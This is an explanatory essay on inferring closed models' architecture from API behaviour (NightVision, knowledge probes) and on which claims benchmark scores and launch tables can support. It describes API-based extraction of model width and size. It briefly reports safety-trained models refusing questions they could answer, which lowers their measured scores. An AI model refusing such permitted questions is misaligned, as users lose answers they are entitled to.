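Suppose a network has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, so it computes three scores from two numbers. The first token's score is the first number, the second token's score is the second number, and the third token's score is their sum. Three prompts give the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4). Someone who sees only these scores can notice that the third always equals the sum of the other two, so two numbers are enough to produce all three. In a real network, counting how many of the scores can vary independently gives the width in the same way.

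In 2024, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson showed that this works through an API that lets callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Major providers have since removed or restricted that feature. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method that needs only response times and the probability of each token the model actually produces.

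NightVision estimates a model's depth, the number of layers, from its response times. When a transformer reads a very long prompt, most of the computation is comparing tokens with one another. Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples this computation, and doubling the number of layers doubles it. NightVision measures how the response time grows with prompt length, calibrates the result on open models and uses the estimated width to solve for the number of layers.

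It then estimates the number of weights by assuming a layout similar to Llama's. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula is approximately

weights = 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width

For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gives about 8.0 billion weights.

### How accurate the estimates are

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12, but off by 49% to 64% in the hardest cases. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the average errors for depth and number of weights were around 50% when the researchers supplied the correct width. For smaller models, these errors were often over 100%.

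When NightVision had to use its own estimate of width on the larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for the number of weights. The smaller error for depth may partly be luck, because if the estimated width is too low, the formula raises the estimated depth, which can cancel out another error.

These estimates are too rough to distinguish Olmo 3 7B, with 6.8 billion weights, from Olmo Hybrid, with 7.0 billion. NightVision also assumes that the model is a transformer, and Ellis and colleagues have not studied how it behaves on hybrids. NightVision therefore offers no reliable way to detect the hybrid's recurrent layers.

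Applying NightVision to leading closed models would be even harder. The APIs for Claude and several GPT and Gemini models return no token probabilities, so the method could not estimate their width. It also works best at temperature 2, which GPT-6 Astra does not accept. Response times depend on hardware and serving software, and the timing estimates have not been tested across varied serving environments. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

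*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its text output alone, by testing how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A network has to store such facts in its weights, and earlier research suggests it can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. Recording a university's founding year, out of 500 possible years, takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a billion facts of this kind would require at least 4.5 billion weights.

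Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and related scores on them to model size, using 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% interval extends about threefold in each direction, so for an estimate of 300 billion weights, it runs from about 100 billion to 900 billion. For models with heavy safety training, the estimate is only a lower bound, because they may refuse questions they could answer.

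This interval is too wide to explain a gap of a few points between two leading models. A more basic problem is that how many facts a model knows depends on its training data as well as its size, and Li notes that post-training can change the result. An analyst who used this estimate to explain another benchmark score would be explaining one end-to-end score with another.

### A known design with an unknown effect

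Suppose an outsider with better methods could establish that system X has 64 layers and system Y has 48. These layer counts would not determine how many points X's architecture adds, which is the unknown in the earlier equation. Account 1, in which the architecture adds 8 points, and account 2, in which it subtracts 3, would both still fit the evidence.

To measure the effect, someone would have to train Y's 48-layer design on X's data with X's methods, then test the result in X's served system. Or they could train X's design with Y's data and methods and test it in Y's system. The two experiments could give different answers, as with the two harnesses.

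Even if we know the sizes of two models, we cannot tell from their scores alone how much size matters. Li describes a common observation that a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU. This does not mean that size has no effect, because better data and training methods could have made up for the smaller size.

Ai2 published the full designs of both Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid, but comparing their two full training runs still cannot separate the effect of the recurrent layers from that of the improved data mix.

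## Which claims a black-box score can support

Scores from two hosted systems cannot show that architecture made the difference, but they can support more modest claims. These are five common ones, starting with the easiest to support:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some system can do a task | One genuine success |
| A product reached a certain score | The test dates, settings and grading rules |
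| One product beat another | A shared protocol and a gap too large for chance |
| One model is better than another | A lead that persists when the prompts, harness and hosting change |
| A design feature caused the difference | An experiment that changes only that feature |

### Valid and invalid examples

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a result in number theory. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that bound to 186. Anyone can check the proof, so the claim that people working with Astra can produce such a result needs no error bar or harness version. But we can't conclude that Astra usually solves problems of this kind, because we can't tell from one success how many attempts failed.

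A product's score supports a claim that states the test conditions, such as "Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's June 2026 test, which counted refusals as failures." It does not support the broader claim that "Claude Fable 5 answers 56% of graduate-level science questions correctly," because the same product scored far higher with its fallback on, and Anthropic later changed the safeguards.

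A comparison of two products needs a protocol that covers both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade all systems in the same way, but says that whether prompts and settings should be identical depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing how well one particular prompt works should use it on every system, while one testing the most each system can do may need a different prompt for each.

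Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) supports a valid comparison of two products on the company's Intelligence Index. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort scored 66 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at "xhigh" effort scored 61. This ranking applies only to that index. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version, 5.0, weights four categories equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Different weights could reverse a close result. The comparison would be invalid if one product's score came from Meta's launch page and the other's from OpenAI's.

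Claims about models are harder to support. People read the same agent score as a measure of the model, of progress on the benchmark or of the deployed agent, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that only the last reading is well defined. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI lists 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. We can't infer from these scores that Astra is the better model, because Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored 60.9% in Anthropic's own test.

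A claim about models is easier to support when their weights are published. In Artificial Analysis' reference deployments, GLM-5.3 led GLM-5.3 Flash by about 8 points on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which supports the claim that GLM-5.3 did better on those questions under that setup. Showing that it is better at everything would take many more tests.

A black-box test can establish some causes. For example, an evaluator can send the same questions at low and high reasoning effort, in random order, and attribute a clear gap in scores to the effort setting. To attribute a gap to a feature of the network, someone has to train matched models. Ai2's smaller experiments support the claim that its hybrid design had a lower prediction error than a transformer trained on the same data mix. Black-box scores cannot support the claim that Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol because of better reinforcement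 learning. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and comparing the two models' scores cannot show how much each contributed.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues set out a stricter framework for scientific research, based on three problems. The versioning problem is that an old result may not describe the system now using the same name. The credit assignment problem is that a reply may depend as much on the surrounding system as on the language model. The information restriction problem is that closed models do not expose the probabilities and internal states that many tests need.

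Token probabilities are one example of restricted information. One test sentence describes a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely ending but physically possible, while "water" is impossible. A researcher with token probabilities can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its top choice is "clothes". A text reply shows only the word the system produced. Similarly, a chatbot asked for a medical diagnosis can write that its second choice has a 20% probability, but that number need not match the probability the network computed.

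They reach these verdicts:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Problems to solve first | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | None | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can verify | Yes | None | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle | Versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Versioning, credit assignment | Yes |
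| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | All three | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | – | Sometimes |

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that today's closed models are generally unsuitable for the last four goals. They advise reviewers to reject papers that use closed models without adequate justification, and they think reported performance alone generally doesn't justify choosing a closed model over an open one.

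Open weights do not remove every confound either. If the training data included the test questions, the score may be too high, and checking this requires the data as well as the weights. Ai2's Olmo models are among the few that come with both.

The framework is not quite consistent about what makes it hard to measure what a model does. The summary lists only versioning, but the discussion of credit assignment adds that researchers must also separate the model from the system around it. These positions are compatible if the summary is about products and the discussion is about models. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, with stable versions, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, as long as they did not try to explain why one did better.

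### When the whole system is the right thing to test

A company that buys a chatbot for its customers gets the hidden instructions, safeguards and output limits along with the neural network, so it needs a test that includes them. The International Network advises evaluators to test under conditions close to real use. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally use deployed systems.

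Someone testing a product wants to measure the product as a whole, so credit assignment is not an obstacle. The versioning problem remains, but how much it matters depends on the age of the score. In the monitoring study that tracked token probabilities, most endpoints showed no sign of change over four months, so a score from last month will often still apply. A buyer can also repeat the test before signing a contract and at intervals afterwards. A scientist making a lasting claim about language models, however, needs the system to stay available.

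Limits on the information a product returns still matter to some buyers. A hospital that needs a trustworthy confidence estimate with each diagnosis may be unable to get one from a product that returns only text, however accurate its answers are.

Accuracy from a single run also gives many buyers too little information. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, explains why. Two agents can both score 70% when one always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task. The Princeton researchers add that 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks the work but not when the agent acts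 alone.

Regulators may need two kinds of test. They should test the product to judge what the public receives, but they need the model without its safeguards to judge what could happen if someone got around them. An ordinary API does not provide that access. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A product test is well suited to showing external validity, which means that results carry over to real conditions, but its results are hard to reproduce if the company can change the product the next day.

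Michaelov and colleagues are right to hold claims about models and causes to a strict standard. But a dated, well-documented test of a product is good evidence about that product, and without such tests buyers would have only the companies' own figures.

### Reading the September 2026 launch tables

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other. The figures below, all percentages except the index, come from OpenAI's launch page, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and Artificial Analysis.

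| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 75.4 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 49.6 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Muse Spark ranks first and Fable last in the top two rows, but Fable ranks first in the third. Only the third row contains scores from a single organisation's protocol. Marie (2026) traced the sources of the DeepSWE figures in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard, while the 67.4% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's system card.

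Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the protocol is the same. But a comparison can mislead if a company runs its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort, then uses older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

Two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, appear in both companies' tables, so a reader can use them to check whether the tables are comparable:

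| Benchmark | Sol, OpenAI's table | Sol, Meta's table | Opus 5, OpenAI's table | Opus 5, Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 65.7 | 62.7 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 46.7 | 26.9 | 50.3 |

The shared scores on DeepSWE differ by 0.3 points, so it is reasonable to say that Muse Spark and Astra had similar reported results. Their 1.3-point gap is too small to rank them without uncertainty intervals and details of both harnesses.

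On AutomationBench, Meta's and OpenAI's scores for the same models differ by 23 to 29 points, so the two companies cannot have run the same test in the same way. If anything, their tables suggest that Astra would beat Muse Spark on a shared test, even though its reported score is lower (41.4% against 49.6%). Astra is more than 14 points ahead of both Sol and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark falls between them in Meta's.

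The grading rule can change which model scores higher, even within one table. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta reports 66.9% for Muse Spark and 68.3% for Opus 5 when partly completed tasks earn credit. When only complete successes count, Muse Spark is slightly ahead, at 32.0% compared with 31.4%.

A published score may also come from a setting that some customers can't buy. Meta's scores for Muse Spark come from its "max" setting, which was in limited preview for partners at launch. Other customers could buy only the "xhigh" setting, which scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index.

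The launch tables therefore show what each company reported for its product, and the index row compares all three products under one protocol. These results do not establish which model is better at coding or why.

### Rewriting an overreaching sentence

On its page, OpenAI calls GPT‑6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date." The coding table on the same page compares Astra with five other models on six benchmarks. Astra has the highest score on three. Claude Fable 5 is ahead on both versions of FrontierCode, and Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Muse Spark is not in the table.

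Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE. OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which can favour a model tested at many effort levels. If a model performed equally well at five effort levels and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five scores would overstate its performance by about 2.3 points on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because more effort often improves results.

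On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points. Anthropic's standard error for Fable was about 1.6 points. If Astra's was the same, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +7 points, so the scores don't establish which model is better even on these particular tasks.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of six models on three of six coding benchmarks, counting each model's best reported result. This claim does not cover models outside the table or software engineering in general. To show that Astra beat the others as a product, OpenAI would have to run all six models in one documented setup and report uncertainty intervals.

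### What to report with a score

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it in January 2026 for comment until 31 March. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on the draft but does not cover how to interpret results.

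According to the Princeton comment, NIST tells evaluators in its draft to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for each question as well as totals. NIST also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models.

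A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, or at least to see why a new result differs. Here is an invented record for a coding benchmark:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint and dates | The developer's own API, dated model name, 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and template, with a log of earlier drafts and their scores |
| Settings | High effort, 64,000-token output limit, default temperature |
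| Tools | Command line and file editor, no web access |
| Harness | Name, exact version and code, with a limit of 100 steps |
| Failures and retries | 14 server errors, each retried up to three times; two attempts never finished and counted as wrong; nine refusals counted as wrong, with no fallback |
| Repeats | 100 tasks, five runs each |
| Score and intervals | 62.4% (312 of 500 attempts), ±2.5 points for these tasks and ±8.1 for similar tasks |
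| Grading | Hidden tests, all of which must pass; a person checked 50 transcripts |

Both intervals use Miller's formula and assume an average sampling noise of 0.08 per attempt.

The log of earlier prompts follows the International Network's advice to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without the log, readers cannot tell how many prompts the evaluator tried.

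It is worth saving a dated copy of any launch table quoted in a report. Marie, writing on 5 September, reports that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row lists 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. OpenAI's page lists 44.5% and 52.6%, so the company may have revised the table after launch.

### What companies could offer

Companies could help product comparisons most by offering fixed versions of the whole served system. They could return an identifier with every reply and change it whenever the weights, hidden instructions, safeguards or hosting software changed, so that evaluators could tell whether two tests used the same system. Long-term access to old versions, which Michaelov and colleagues also recommend, would let others repeat the tests.

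To support claims about models, Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies host language models without the surrounding system, or give users more control over that system. Companies could also return probabilities for tokens that the researcher chooses, so that researchers could score likelihoods and compare "leaves" with "water". However, such access can reveal a network's width and perhaps help competitors. Limiting it to vetted researchers would reduce that risk, but fewer people could then check the results.

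When safeguards affect a score, a company could publish the fallback rate and the results with safeguards on and off, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench 2.1. It could also publish the results for each task.

A company could support claims about architecture by publishing small matched experiments like Ai2's, without releasing its main model's weights. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account unless they could repeat the experiments.

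NIST released draft guidance and templates for public AI documentation in July 2026. A common template could make disclosures easier to compare, but it cannot replace access to a stable system or a matched experiment.

Researchers who need to explain a model's behaviour can often use open weights instead of waiting for companies to change. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project let them access the internal states of widely used open models for free and without their own hardware.
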